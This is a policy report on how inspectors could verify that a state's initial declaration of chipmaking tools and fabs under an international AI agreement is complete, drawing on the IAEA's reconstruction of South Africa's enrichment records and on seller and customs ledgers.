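# Verifying that a state's initial declaration of chipmaking tools and fabs is complete

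## What an initial declaration is and why its completeness matters

An initial declaration is a list of a state's holdings of whatever an agreement limits, which the state hands over when the agreement takes effect. Arms-control negotiators have used such lists for a century. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships, and under the START I treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged site diagrams and coordinates for their strategic arms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites both as precedents for a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development.

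Limits on AI would apply to the specialised chips on which companies train and run large models. The declaration would cover the factories that make those chips (fabs) and the machines inside them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML of the Netherlands builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore watch production at a small number of places, provided they know about all of them. The declaration is their baseline, and the hard part is finding out whether a state has left something off it.

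### How a fab makes a chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds many copies of a chip on it, layer by layer. For each layer, a deposition machine adds a film, a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive resist over it, and a scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. A developer then washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film where the resist is gone. Implantation machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Other machines heat, polish and clean the wafer, and inspection machines look for defects and measure the lines. An advanced wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, with many hundreds of steps in all, over two or three months. Another plant then cuts up the wafer and packages the chips, which for an AI chip means mounting stacks of fast memory beside the processor.

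The scanner largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water between lens and wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print in one exposure what an immersion scanner needs several exposures to print. Chinese fabs have made AI chips with immersion scanners, though the extra exposures make this slower. In this report, "process tool" means any other machine that works on or measures the wafer. A large fab has tens of scanners and many hundreds of process tools.

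### What the list would contain

An initial declaration has to cover fabs (including those under construction), research lines, and chipmaking tools in every condition. If it covered only machines now running in working fabs, a state would have several easy places to hide others. Research lines, whether in institutes or in a toolmaker's own demonstration rooms, use the same machines as production fabs at lower volume. Engineers can install a crated scanner and put it to work, and an idle machine takes even less effort to bring back into use. They may also be able to reassemble a dismantled machine from its modules.

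Scher and colleagues address the same problem with chips, and their solution would also apply to chipmaking tools. Under their draft, broken, surplus or decommissioned AI chips count as working chips until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction. With a similar rule for tools, a state that said it had scrapped a tool would have to provide evidence.

Each tool would need an entry along these lines.

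| Field | What the state records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker and model | Manufacturer, type, later upgrades | Shows what the machine can do, and whose sales books should contain it |
| Serial number | The maker's number on the frame and main modules | Ties one machine to one sale, and prevents a state from showing the same machine at two sites |
| Location | Site, building, position on the floor | Lets an inspector walk up to it |
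| Status | Running, idle, stored, dismantled | Separates capacity in use from capacity in reserve |
| History | Seller, delivery date, earlier owners and sites | Connects the machine to records outside the state |

Most of these fields have counterparts in published proposals. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a duty to report the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of AI chips and of the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues' register of chips would list location, type, quantity and serial numbers. Neither list includes history. History is tedious to compile, but without it an inspector who confirms that a machine is present has no way to connect it to a past sale, and sales records are one of the few places where an unlisted machine might show up.

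### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything on it exists and is as described, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs on it. These two properties need different tests, and a good result on one is very weak evidence of the other.

Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by sampling it. Baker gives a formula for how many items they must examine. For a single round of checks it reduces to n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N), where N is the number of items on the list, M the number of false ones that would amount to a serious violation, and p the chance of catching at least one. Suppose a state lists 1,000 tools, of which 50 are not what it claims. To have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one, inspectors need to examine 45 tools, which takes a few days. If the state had instead left 50 real tools off the list, inspectors could examine all 1,000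 entries and find nothing wrong, because a sample from the list can't include a tool that isn't on it. To test completeness, they have to start outside the declaration, from a seller's records or a physical building, and then check whether the tools they find are declared.

Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, began pairing the words "correct" and "complete" in the early 1990s. Until then, inspectors had mostly audited the plants that states had declared, so a state could keep accurate records at those plants while it built another elsewhere. In 1991, inspectors with special powers granted after the Gulf War uncovered enrichment work that Iraq had never declared. That September, the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify the completeness of South Africa's inventory of nuclear installations and material, and in 1992 North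 Korea submitted its first report. By March 1995, the agency's Board of Governors had formally endorsed using the safeguards system to verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete.

The track record suggests that completeness was the weaker side, since the states that cheated did so mostly by leaving things out. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. He infers this from the absence of any such report in a wide range of sources, and he notes that Iraq and Yugoslavia planned diversions but never carried them out. He counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be an undeclared facility: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the first three investigations, and none of the four began mainly with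 the IAEA's own routine procedures. Almost all of these cases involved states that had not brought into force the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, so the record may understate what inspectors could do today.

### Why the first day matters so much

Later accounting cannot correct an omission from the initial declaration, because it starts from the declared stock. Inspectors add arrivals to that stock and subtract removals to calculate how many tools they should find. Suppose a state owns 120 scanners but declares 110. Over the next two years, it imports 15 under supervision and scraps 5 in front of inspectors. The inspectors expect 110 + 15 − 5 = 120 scanners and count 120 at the declared sites, but the state has 130. The ten undeclared scanners are absent from both the expected total and the count, so future inspections will also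 miss them unless another kind of evidence reveals them.

Koopmanschap and Barten make the corresponding argument for chips. They divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that already exist outside it. If inspectors solve the problem of new chips, they argue, the search for hidden capacity "is needed only at agreement entry", since no chips can leak into unmonitored channels afterwards. Inspectors would then make one large search at the start instead of searching indefinitely.

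Koopmanschap and Barten also show how much can go untraced when nobody has declared anything. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They give no such estimate for chipmaking tools.

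Their reasoning should hold for tools as well, so long as inspectors can see every new tool that a state buys or builds. The argument about chips also depends on the tool list, because the claim that no new chip escapes monitoring assumes that inspectors know every machine that can make one. Baker states that if a state truthfully reports all its chipmaking sites, all the machines at those sites and their output, there can be no secret production. If the tool list is incomplete, inspectors must also search for hidden chips made after the first day, because an unlisted production line can keep making them.

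An omitted tool also stays useful for longer than an omitted chip. Scher and colleagues observe that AI chips typically last only a few years, while manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many years. A state could therefore keep using a hidden, working scanner to make new chips as a hidden stockpile of older ones lost its value.

A few missing tools could matter even if, as Koopmanschap and Barten hold, covert fabs cannot at present produce frontier AI chips. A state could put an undeclared tool in a declared fab, among hundreds of similar machines, and report lower output than the fab achieves. Baker treats this as a separate route to secret production. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect covert fabs to become more feasible, because as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, a smaller and simpler fab could supply it. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside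 chips for that reason.

### What the published proposals provide

No state has yet declared its chipmaking tools. Talks between governments have so far led only to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Washington announced on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November.

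Researchers have proposed going further. Koopmanschap and Barten sort eight proposals by the measures they include, and three include fab inspections. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would use inspections to establish how many chips a fab makes, what kind they are, and whether they carry any hardware controls that states had agreed on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to checking the equipment, because their inspectors would audit a fab's inventory and check that it has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims. The third proposal is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which is not among the eight, combines fab inspections, for instance to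 enforce a cap on output, with surveillance to detect the construction of new fabs.

These inspections mostly check what a known fab is doing. The proposals are less detailed on how to establish which tools exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a register of components critical to frontier chip production, backed by declarations and supply-chain audits. Scher and Thiergart would register key production facilities and track EUV machines, which they think could prevent covert chip production for years. For existing chips, they would have countries report their data centres and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. This tests whether a declaration is correct, but they rely on national intelligence to find undisclosed sites.

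The imbalance is clearest in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must submit a register of its larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. For chipmaking equipment, the articles on production regulate sales and transfers. Those between parties require the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The articles do not require a similar register of machines already in place, and they leave the methods for monitoring fabs to a future annex. The transfer rules therefore do not cover a scanner that was installed years ago and has not moved since.

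*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses completeness directly, but for computing power. One of its goals is to verify that no actor has hidden AI data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists the paper as covering the tracking of chip production but not fab inspections.

Baker's earlier paper on nuclear verification comes closest to a check on a tool baseline. To find undeclared machines in declared fabs, he would have inspectors search the floor, compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms, and monitor the fab's purchases and what passes through its gates. For undeclared fabs, he lists satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring of suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. He stresses that the scheme is "not a policy suggestion", only a demonstration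 that methods with a nuclear precedent could work. However, the monitoring of purchases and gates would begin only when the agreement does, and he does not describe any reconstruction of earlier deliveries. If a state had bought a scanner eight years before the agreement and moved it to an unlisted building, only intelligence or a challenge inspection of the right building could find it.

None of these authors appears to have set out how inspectors would check a baseline of tools. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables are consistent with this. Seven of the eight proposals in their tables include a registry of where chips are, but the tables have no row for a registry of tools. The rows are broad, so a detail from one of the longer reports could have been folded into one of them. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the field has spent more effort on checking that monitored facilities comply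 than on finding what is not monitored.

### Which machines to list

The drafters of a declaration would have to decide early which types of equipment it should cover. Listing only scanners is appealing because every patterned layer on an advanced chip requires one. Scanners are also large and expensive, and very few companies build them, so one team could check the list for a whole country. Listing only EUV scanners, which a single company makes, would be too narrow because it would leave out the immersion scanners that have already produced AI chips.

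A declaration that must list all tools is harder to falsify than one that must list only scanners. Under a scanners-only rule, a state with a hidden production line has to conceal only its scanners, because it doesn't have to declare the etching and deposition machines beside them. Under an all-tools rule, it has to conceal every type of machine on the line, and each type has its own makers, shippers and service engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that each type has a 30 percent chance of turning up in somebody's records. A state hiding only scanners would escape notice 70 percent of the time, while a state hiding five types would escape notice 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power) if the chances were independent. They would not be fully independent, since one freight company might carry all the machines, but having to hide more types would still make detection more likely.

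A broader declaration is longer, so it is likely to contain more mistakes. If one entry in a hundred contains an honest mistake, a list of 300 scanners has about three errors to investigate and a list of 10,000 tools has about a hundred, any of which could hide a real omission. It is also harder to decide which tools belong on the broader list, because makers of memory, displays and power electronics use many of the same process tools. Scher and colleagues define AI chipmaking equipment broadly enough to include lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging, and note that an annex would have to supply a fuller list.

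How many states face this burden depends on who can buy the machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for keeping the supply chain concentrated, partly because fewer facilities would then need monitoring, and urges governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a later verification regime. For states that already have fabs, a two-tier list is probably the sensible compromise. It would have a full entry for every EUV and immersion scanner, wherever it is located, and a count of process tools by type at each site, with serial numbers for the types that are hardest to replace. Inspectors could then no longer trace every etching machine to its sale. Whether that is acceptable depends on the significant gap, meaning the smallest omission that would matter to the agreement.

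## How inspectors rebuilt South Africa's enrichment output from records

Inspectors have to check any declaration of chipmaking machines against years of activity that none of them saw. The nearest precedent is the IAEA's work in South Africa from 1991 to 1993. VERTIC (2021), a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, calls it the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme had produced outside international safeguards. South Africa had enriched uranium for fifteen years before it declared its stock.

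South Africa signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September 1991. Four days later, the agency's General Conference passed its resolution on completeness (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, 1995). South Africa submitted its initial report, the equivalent of an initial declaration, on 30 October. The IAEA's Director General appointed a team of senior safeguards staff in November, and the agency published the team's findings in September 1992 and September 1993. Inspectors spent 21 months comparing operating records with declared output, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation of South Africa (AEC), the state body that ran the plants.

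### Feed, product and tails

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, the feed, into product, which has a higher percentage of uranium-235 than the feed, and tails, which have a lower one. Power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, typically at 3 to 5 percent. Above 20 percent the product counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and South Africa's bombs needed HEU of 80 percent or more. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so all the uranium-235 in the feed must leave as product, tails or losses, or still be in the pipes. A balance compares the amount that entered with the total of these, and any difference is a discrepancy.

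South Africa produced all of its HEU at the Pilot Enrichment Plant, or Y-Plant, near Pretoria. The plant mixed uranium hexafluoride gas with hydrogen and spun the mixture inside small stationary tubes. According to Stumpf, the first stages started up at the end of 1974, the whole plant ran from March 1977, and operators drew off the first HEU in January 1978. In August 1979 the two gases reacted and shut the plant down. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no more HEU until July 1981. It made reactor fuel instead for about six months in 1986, and closed on 1 February 1990.

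When the inspectors arrived, workers had already removed the stages that produced the highest enrichment. Nobody could run the plant for a month to measure its output, so the team had to work it out from records.

### The records and how the team used them

The AEC first offered the Y-Plant's operating records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team welcomed these but did not think they were sufficient. The AEC then agreed to add the plant's accounting records and electricity consumption, the records of a second, larger enrichment plant, and the history of all flows of nuclear material, including imports. It also agreed to provide the yearly figures for missing material that it had calculated for its own financial control.

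Safeguards agreements oblige a state to keep such records for only five years. Many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s, and "fortunately", the team noted, nobody had destroyed them. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory series of conversations with former IAEA staff, Demetrius Perricos, who headed the team, says the agency could assess completeness only because South Africa had kept fifteen years of records. The first of Kelley's six lessons in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), which draw on his own part in the South African inspections, is not to destroy evidence before anyone can analyse it thoroughly. To rely less on luck, an agreement on chipmaking tools could oblige states, toolmakers and fab owners to preserve their purchase, installation and production records from the day of signature, before the declaration falls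 due.

The team could not read fifteen years of logs line by line, so it checked a random selection for overall consistency and closely read the logs from periods when production had fluctuated. Focusing on those periods made sense because a diversion would be easiest to pass off as a technical problem then. The AEC had ordinary explanations for the fluctuations: engineers had fitted improved separating elements, withdrawn low-enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town, and briefly fed the plant with depleted uranium. One inspector in PNNL's series recalls recreating the plant's operations with hand calculators.

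The records were valuable because they were varied. The team had electricity figures, logs of which stages were available and when, operating parameters, registers of feed and product, and records of transfers between plants. If the operators had drawn off some HEU and left it out of the product register, the other records would still have shown the stages running and using more power than the registered product could account for. To hide the theft, someone would have had to alter several kinds of record so that they still agreed. The IAEA reported that the records were consistent with one another and with the declared production over the plant's whole life.

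But the electricity figures began only in 1980, so that check did not cover the first HEU campaign, which ran from January 1978 to August 1979.

The team also analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium, using both destructive and non-destructive methods. It traced the HEU to the plants that converted it or made it into fuel, and the declared amount matched the amount that the records showed entering those plants. Waste was harder to account for. Perricos describes thousands of drums on a hill, full of old filters and uranium deposits, which the team wanted to measure roughly so that it could complete the material balance. Proper random sampling was difficult because there were cobras and because it would sometimes have required the last drum in the last row, which was hard to reach.

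### Dating the ink and paper

Old records are useful only if they date from the time they describe. A state with something to hide could write new logs to match its declaration, and if it did so carefully, they would be perfectly consistent.

South Africa did not let the inspectors take the original logs out of the country, but it allowed them some samples. The IAEA gave these to the FBI and to agencies of other countries, which dated the ink and paper. According to Perricos, the agencies all found that the dates were right. He does not give the number of samples or the precision of the dating. This was the first time the IAEA had tested whether a state's records were authentic. The inspector who reconstructed the plant's operations had never doubted the logs. After enough time with them, he recognised the habits of the people who filled them in, and he did not think anyone could fake those.

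Dating can establish when somebody wrote a page but not whether the entry was true, so a false set of books written in the 1970s would have passed. Keeping one would have required unusual foresight, because South Africa was then refusing to put the plant under safeguards and had no inspector to deceive. Its engineers also needed true figures to run the plant. A chipmaker that expects an agreement in a few years, however, could start keeping false books now, and dating them later would not expose the false entries.

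Most of a fab's logs are electronic, so inspectors could rarely use ink dating. The closest substitute is probably a record that the fab's owner does not control, such as a toolmaker's service log or an electricity company's meter readings.

### The first balance did not close

In September 1992 the team reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants. For the Y-Plant, it pointed to the tails, or depleted uranium, as the source. The AEC had measured its enriched product by methods in line with the safeguards practice of the time, but it had no formal quality control programme for its measurements of the tails. The AEC explained that the plant's managers had placed little financial value on them.

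The AEC had calculated missing material for every year of operation and gave the IAEA the results, but the team left them out of its evaluation because it considered them too uncertain. The plant had lacked suitable instruments for measuring the uranium held up inside the equipment, and its managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain the condensers. Other low-value material went unrecorded. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) adds that nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went to the weapons programme, which the president revealed in March 1993, because those involved had thought of it as ordinary metal.

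South Africa's records were good for expensive material but poor for cheap material. Commercial firms probably keep books the same way. A fab owner knows exactly where its scanners are because they are so expensive, but may have only a vague idea of what happened to a twelve-year-old etching machine it already wrote off.

The team's first conclusion was that it had "no evidence that the inventory of nuclear material" in the declaration "was incomplete". It considered the declared amounts consistent with the historical records after allowing for the "inherent difficulties" of data covering fifteen years and for the quality of the accounting. The strength of this conclusion depends on how thorough the search was. The search was extensive, but it left a discrepancy in the most important balance, and the report did not give the size of that discrepancy.

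### How large the error could be

South Africa has never published how much HEU it made, arguing that publication would not serve non-proliferation because the material was all in one place. Outsiders have had to estimate the amount, most fully in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994). Cochran, who worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, took most of his inputs from figures the AEC released in 1993. He took the total mass of tails from sources he did not name.

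Let F, H, L and T be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the HEU, the low-enriched product and the tails, and let x be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Leaving losses aside, two equations must hold:

F = H + L + T

x_F F = x_H H + x_L L + x_T T

The first says that all the uranium goes somewhere, and the second says the same of the uranium-235. Substituting the first into the second removes the feed and gives the uranium-235 in the HEU:

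x_H H = [x_H / (x_H − x_F)] × [(x_F − x_T) T − (x_L − x_F) L]

The tails contain less uranium-235 than the feed did, and the difference must have gone into the product. The Y-Plant left about 370,643 kilograms of tails, with an average of 0.456 percent uranium-235. That is 0.255 percentage points below natural uranium, a difference of about 945 kilograms of uranium-235 across all the tails. Cochran treats this as an upper limit, because not all of the tails came from making HEU for weapons. He subtracts about 14,000 kilograms of tails for research reactor fuel, about 25,000 for power reactor fuel, and about 37,000 for the two start-ups, when the plant produced tails before any product. The remaining 295,000 kilograms imply that the HEU should contain about 758 kilograms of uranium-235.

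The trouble is the 0.456. The AEC put its standard error at 0.071 percentage points, which is nearly a sixth of the value. Statisticians usually take two standard errors on either side as the range that will contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. Two standard errors here are 0.142 points, and 0.142 percent of 370,643 kilograms is 526 kilograms. So the expected amount was 758 kilograms, give or take 526. (The abstract of Cochran's article prints 256 for the second number, which conflicts with the rest of the article and looks like a transposition.)

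A gap of a few hundredths of a percentage point matters this much because the tails contained so much material. They held about 1,690 kilograms of uranium-235, more than twice as much as the HEU. Their uranium-235 content also varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the life of the plant. Operators had filled each cylinder in layers, typically five or six, and, as Stumpf explains, had not homogenised the contents, so a sample from one layer was a poor guide to the others.

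Sources disagree about how many cylinders there were. Cochran writes of some 600, while Stumpf, who ran the organisation that owned them, writes of "more than 270". They may have counted different sets, but neither explains the difference. The number would affect how long it takes to sample all the cylinders, but not the balance, which depends on the total mass and the average composition.

The AEC said publicly that the possible error, 526 kilograms, was more than five times the actual discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below about 105 kilograms. Cochran guesses that it was above 88 kilograms, since otherwise the AEC would have said six times, but concedes it could have been lower. He also infers that the declared HEU fell short of the calculated amount, because a surplus would not have caused concern.

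The table converts these quantities into numbers of bombs, using Cochran's assumption that each South African device may have needed as much as 60 kilograms of 90 percent HEU, which contains 54 kilograms of uranium-235.

| Quantity | Uranium-235 (kg) | Equivalent in bombs |
|---|---|---|
| HEU that the balance predicts | 758 | 14 |
| HEU on hand, as Cochran estimates it | 662 | 12 |
| Two-standard-error uncertainty | 526 | about 10 |
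| Discrepancy, at most | 105 | about 2 |

On these numbers, the discrepancy was well within the measurement error. It would have vanished if the tails had averaged 0.484 percent instead of 0.456, a difference of less than half a standard error. But South Africa, which built six bombs, could also have hidden about 324 kilograms of uranium, enough for six more, and the balance would still have closed within its normal margin. To reduce the uncertainty to one bomb's worth of uranium, the AEC would have needed to know the average composition of the tails about ten times as precisely as it did.

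The number of bombs also depends on the design. Cochran calculates that a more advanced implosion device, of the kind South Africa was researching, could be built with only 12.5 kilograms of uranium-235. At that amount per bomb, the discrepancy would be enough for eight bombs and the uncertainty enough for about forty.

Cochran's central estimate changed little when he revised his inputs. In an earlier draft, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1993), he assumed only 15,000 kilograms of start-up tails and estimated that South Africa had 731 kilograms of 90 percent HEU on hand, give or take 24. In the published version, he raised the start-up figure to 37,000 kilograms and revised other details of the plant's history, which gave an estimate of 735 kilograms, give or take 53. That margin covers only his assumptions about how the plant divided its time, not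 the much larger error in the tails.

Tools are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can count them. Each scanner has a serial number, so a balance of scanners can have missing or false entries but no measurement error. The enrichment case is a closer guide to balances of chips, wafers and materials, where the quantities are large and some of the output is scrap. Scrapped wafers could easily make a fab's balance uncertain, as tails did for the enrichment plant, if nobody has counted the good chips on them.

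### How the team reduced the discrepancy

After the first findings, members of the team visited South Africa four more times. They concentrated on the Y-Plant's HEU and went through the records again, this time looking at specific periods of operation and the shutdowns between them, back to the plant's first start-up. By September 1993 they had examined many thousands of records and held copies of several thousand, and samples of the originals.

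Chemical losses explained part of the discrepancy. The AEC supplied technical reports from the plant's working life describing losses specific to its gas mixture and construction materials. Uranium that reacts with hydrogen or the equipment walls drops out of the gas and does not reach the product or tails cylinders. An accountant who does not know about these losses will expect more HEU than the plant delivered, which is the direction of the discrepancy that Cochran inferred. The IAEA reported a "substantial reduction" in the discrepancy after these clarifications, but it did not publish the old or new figure or say how much each explanation contributed.

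The team also used the operating records and technical data to estimate how much HEU the Y-Plant could have made, and compared this with the amount the state declared. This report calls such a comparison a capacity check. It avoids the main weakness of the balance because an estimate based on running time and plant performance does not depend on the average composition of 370 tonnes of tails.

Cochran's figures give a rough idea of what a capacity check can catch. He estimates that the plant made about 843 kilograms of 90 percent HEU over about 110 months, or a little under 8 kilograms a month. At that rate, producing enough for one bomb took seven or eight months. To hide that much HEU, the operators would have had to conceal that much running time or explain it as a breakdown, in both the power figures and the stage logs. Because Cochran derived his total from the tails, this is only an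 order-of-magnitude estimate. It fits Stumpf's recollection that the arms maker finished fewer than one device a year, matching the pace of the plant's output.

The balance and the capacity check were not fully independent, since both relied on the operator's own records. Falsified logs could have made both wrong at once. The dating of the ink and paper therefore mattered a great deal, even though it takes up only a few lines in the participants' recollections.

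The second findings were stronger than the first. In 1992 the team had said that it had found nothing wrong, but now it reported that two calculations agreed with the declaration. Given the uncertainties normal in such data, the IAEA wrote, it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 in the Y-Plant's products and tails was consistent with the feed. It used the same phrase for the capacity check, which found that the amounts of HEU the plant could have made were "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". The IAEA did not certify in either report that the declaration was complete.

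### Whether the conclusion was justified

In her chapter of Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), Jodi Lieberman objects that the team declared the balance consistent even though the AEC had never properly weighed or analysed the tails. She asks whether the poor accounting might have been a ruse to create just enough uncertainty to satisfy the inspectors. She also reports that before March 1993 AEC employees had instructions to lie to inspectors about undeclared facilities, which is a good reason to rely little on the AEC's own statements.

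She offers no direct evidence for the ruse, and carelessness is a more likely explanation. Another chapter of the same book describes how the United States lost track of almost six tonnes of its bomb material, mostly in the early decades of the Cold War, when its factories put fast production ahead of accurate records. The Y-Plant's managers seem to have had the same priorities.

Lieberman cites declassified memos in which the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the CIA's doubts about the amount of HEU South Africa had declared. In March 1992 the bureau argued that nobody could yet conclude that South Africa had cheated, because it had reportedly kept poor records of its enriched output. That August the bureau called the evidence ambiguous and saw no basis for thinking that cheating was the more likely explanation. Both memos predate the IAEA's first findings. The bureau was repeating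 a report that the records were poor, which is hard to reconcile with the account of the inspectors, who read the logs and described them as detailed enough to reconstruct fifteen years of operation.

The best evidence in South Africa's favour may have come later. Lieberman writes that when managers in the IAEA's safeguards department questioned the missing mass balance, the South Africans had to spend several years weighing and analysing the contents of the roughly 600 cylinders. They found considerably more than originally estimated (she says HEU, but presumably means uranium-235), and the inspectors said that the discrepancy had shrunk significantly. Cochran had warned that a better measurement could just as easily enlarge the discrepancy as reduce it, so South Africa could have failed this test. However, Lieberman gives no figures and still wonders whether the new measurements accounted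 for everything.

Kelley calls the verification of nuclear material in South Africa complicated but "well within the capability" of the IAEA's accountants. That seems a fair judgement of the method, but the result is harder to judge from outside because the declared amount, the discrepancy and the later measurements of the tails remain unpublished. Governments that had to rely on a similar check of chipmaking tools would probably want to see more of the working.

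### The second plant and the missing shipping documents

The other discrepancy was at the Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant, or Z-Plant, which made low-enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station. Commissioning began in 1984, and the plant reached full operation in August 1988. In 1992 the team thought the measurements of the time might explain this discrepancy too, but a year later it was still unresolved. The team had given it lower priority because the plant was for low-enriched uranium, and the IAEA said only that efforts to clarify it would "now proceed", as far as possible alongside regular inspections.

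This was a reasonable use of the team's time, since nobody can make a bomb directly from uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. But by Cochran's figures, enriching natural uranium to 3.25 percent takes about three-fifths of the work of enriching it to 90 percent, so a hidden stock from the Z-Plant could have saved the Y-Plant much of that work. There was little time to use such a stock, because by the AEC's account the Y-Plant stopped making HEU in November 1989, about fifteen months after the Z-Plant reached full operation.

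Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, confirms in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that work on the low-enriched uranium was continuing in September 1993. He also notes that the agency's safeguards statement for 2011 was the first to include South Africa among the states where it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency could hardly have reached that conclusion if it still had serious doubts about the Z-Plant. But the conclusion covered the country as a whole, came two decades after the declaration, and was not a published resolution of the old material balance.

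South Africa had also imported uranium outside safeguards: natural uranium as feed for the Y-Plant until 1979, depleted uranium for various purposes, and low-enriched uranium for Koeberg in 1981. The AEC withheld the shipping documents from the team to protect its suppliers' identities. The IAEA relied instead on the AEC's own records, which supported the AEC's account, and on samples, which gave no sign that imported low-enriched uranium had been used as feed in the enrichment plants. The 1993 report does not mention the shipping documents.

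Imports can be large enough to affect the material balance. Cochran cites a 1988 trade-press report that a West German middleman had arranged for 60 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to go from China to South Africa. At the reported enrichments of 3 and 2.7 percent, it would have contained about 1,700 kilograms of uranium-235, more than twice the amount in the entire HEU stock. It may well have gone into power reactor fuel, as such uranium normally does. But if a state understates a purchase of that size, its balance starts from a false feed figure, and its later internal records can still be fully consistent with one another.

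The inspectors in South Africa could work around the missing documents because the plant had kept detailed records of what it did with the uranium. No declared fab would have such records for an unlisted scanner, so the seller's paperwork would matter more.

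## Counting imported tools from sellers' and customs records

An imported chipmaking tool leaves records outside the state that owns it. The maker books the sale, a freight company carries the crates, customs officers log them, and the maker's engineers usually spend weeks assembling and testing the machine. Inspectors would also have few sellers to ask. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, estimates that five companies have 80 to 85 percent of the market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron (TEL) of Japan.

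Scanners come from even fewer sellers. Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the market in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In practice, these companies are ASML, Nikon and Canon. With their sales records, an inspector could list nearly every scanner that a state has bought new from abroad.

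### The ledger

For each type of tool, inspectors can combine the records into one sum:

expected tools = shipped in + second-hand arrivals + made at home − re-exported − scrapped with proof

"Shipped in" means new machines from foreign makers. "Second-hand arrivals" are used machines that the state's fabs bought from other fabs or dealers abroad. Domestically made machines need a separate check because their sellers are inside the declaring state.

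In a hypothetical case, foreign makers shipped a state 1,200 tools of one type, its fabs bought 45 used ones abroad, and its own industry built 30. The state re-exported 60 and can prove that it scrapped 90. Inspectors should therefore find 1,200 + 45 + 30 − 60 − 90 = 1,125 tools. The state has declared 1,101, so it must explain the other 24.

The next step is to compare serial numbers. If 1,094 of the 1,125 expected numbers appear in the declaration, 31 expected tools are missing from it. The simple count showed a shortfall of only 24 because the declaration also lists seven tools that are not in the ledger. Inspectors then investigate each of the 31.

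| What inspectors find | Tools explained | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 31 |
| The maker rebuilt the tool and gave it a new number | 6 | 25 |
| The tool is in a fab abroad after an unrecorded resale | 8 | 17 |
| The buyer cancelled and the tool never left the maker's country | 5 | 12 |
| A scrapyard still has the numbered frame | 4 | 8 |

Eight tools remain unexplained. The six rebuilt tools also account for six of the seven extras. The seventh is a used machine that the state declared but no seller had reported. This suggests the state was honest about that machine, but it also shows that the ledger can miss used machines, so others could have arrived the same way without being declared.

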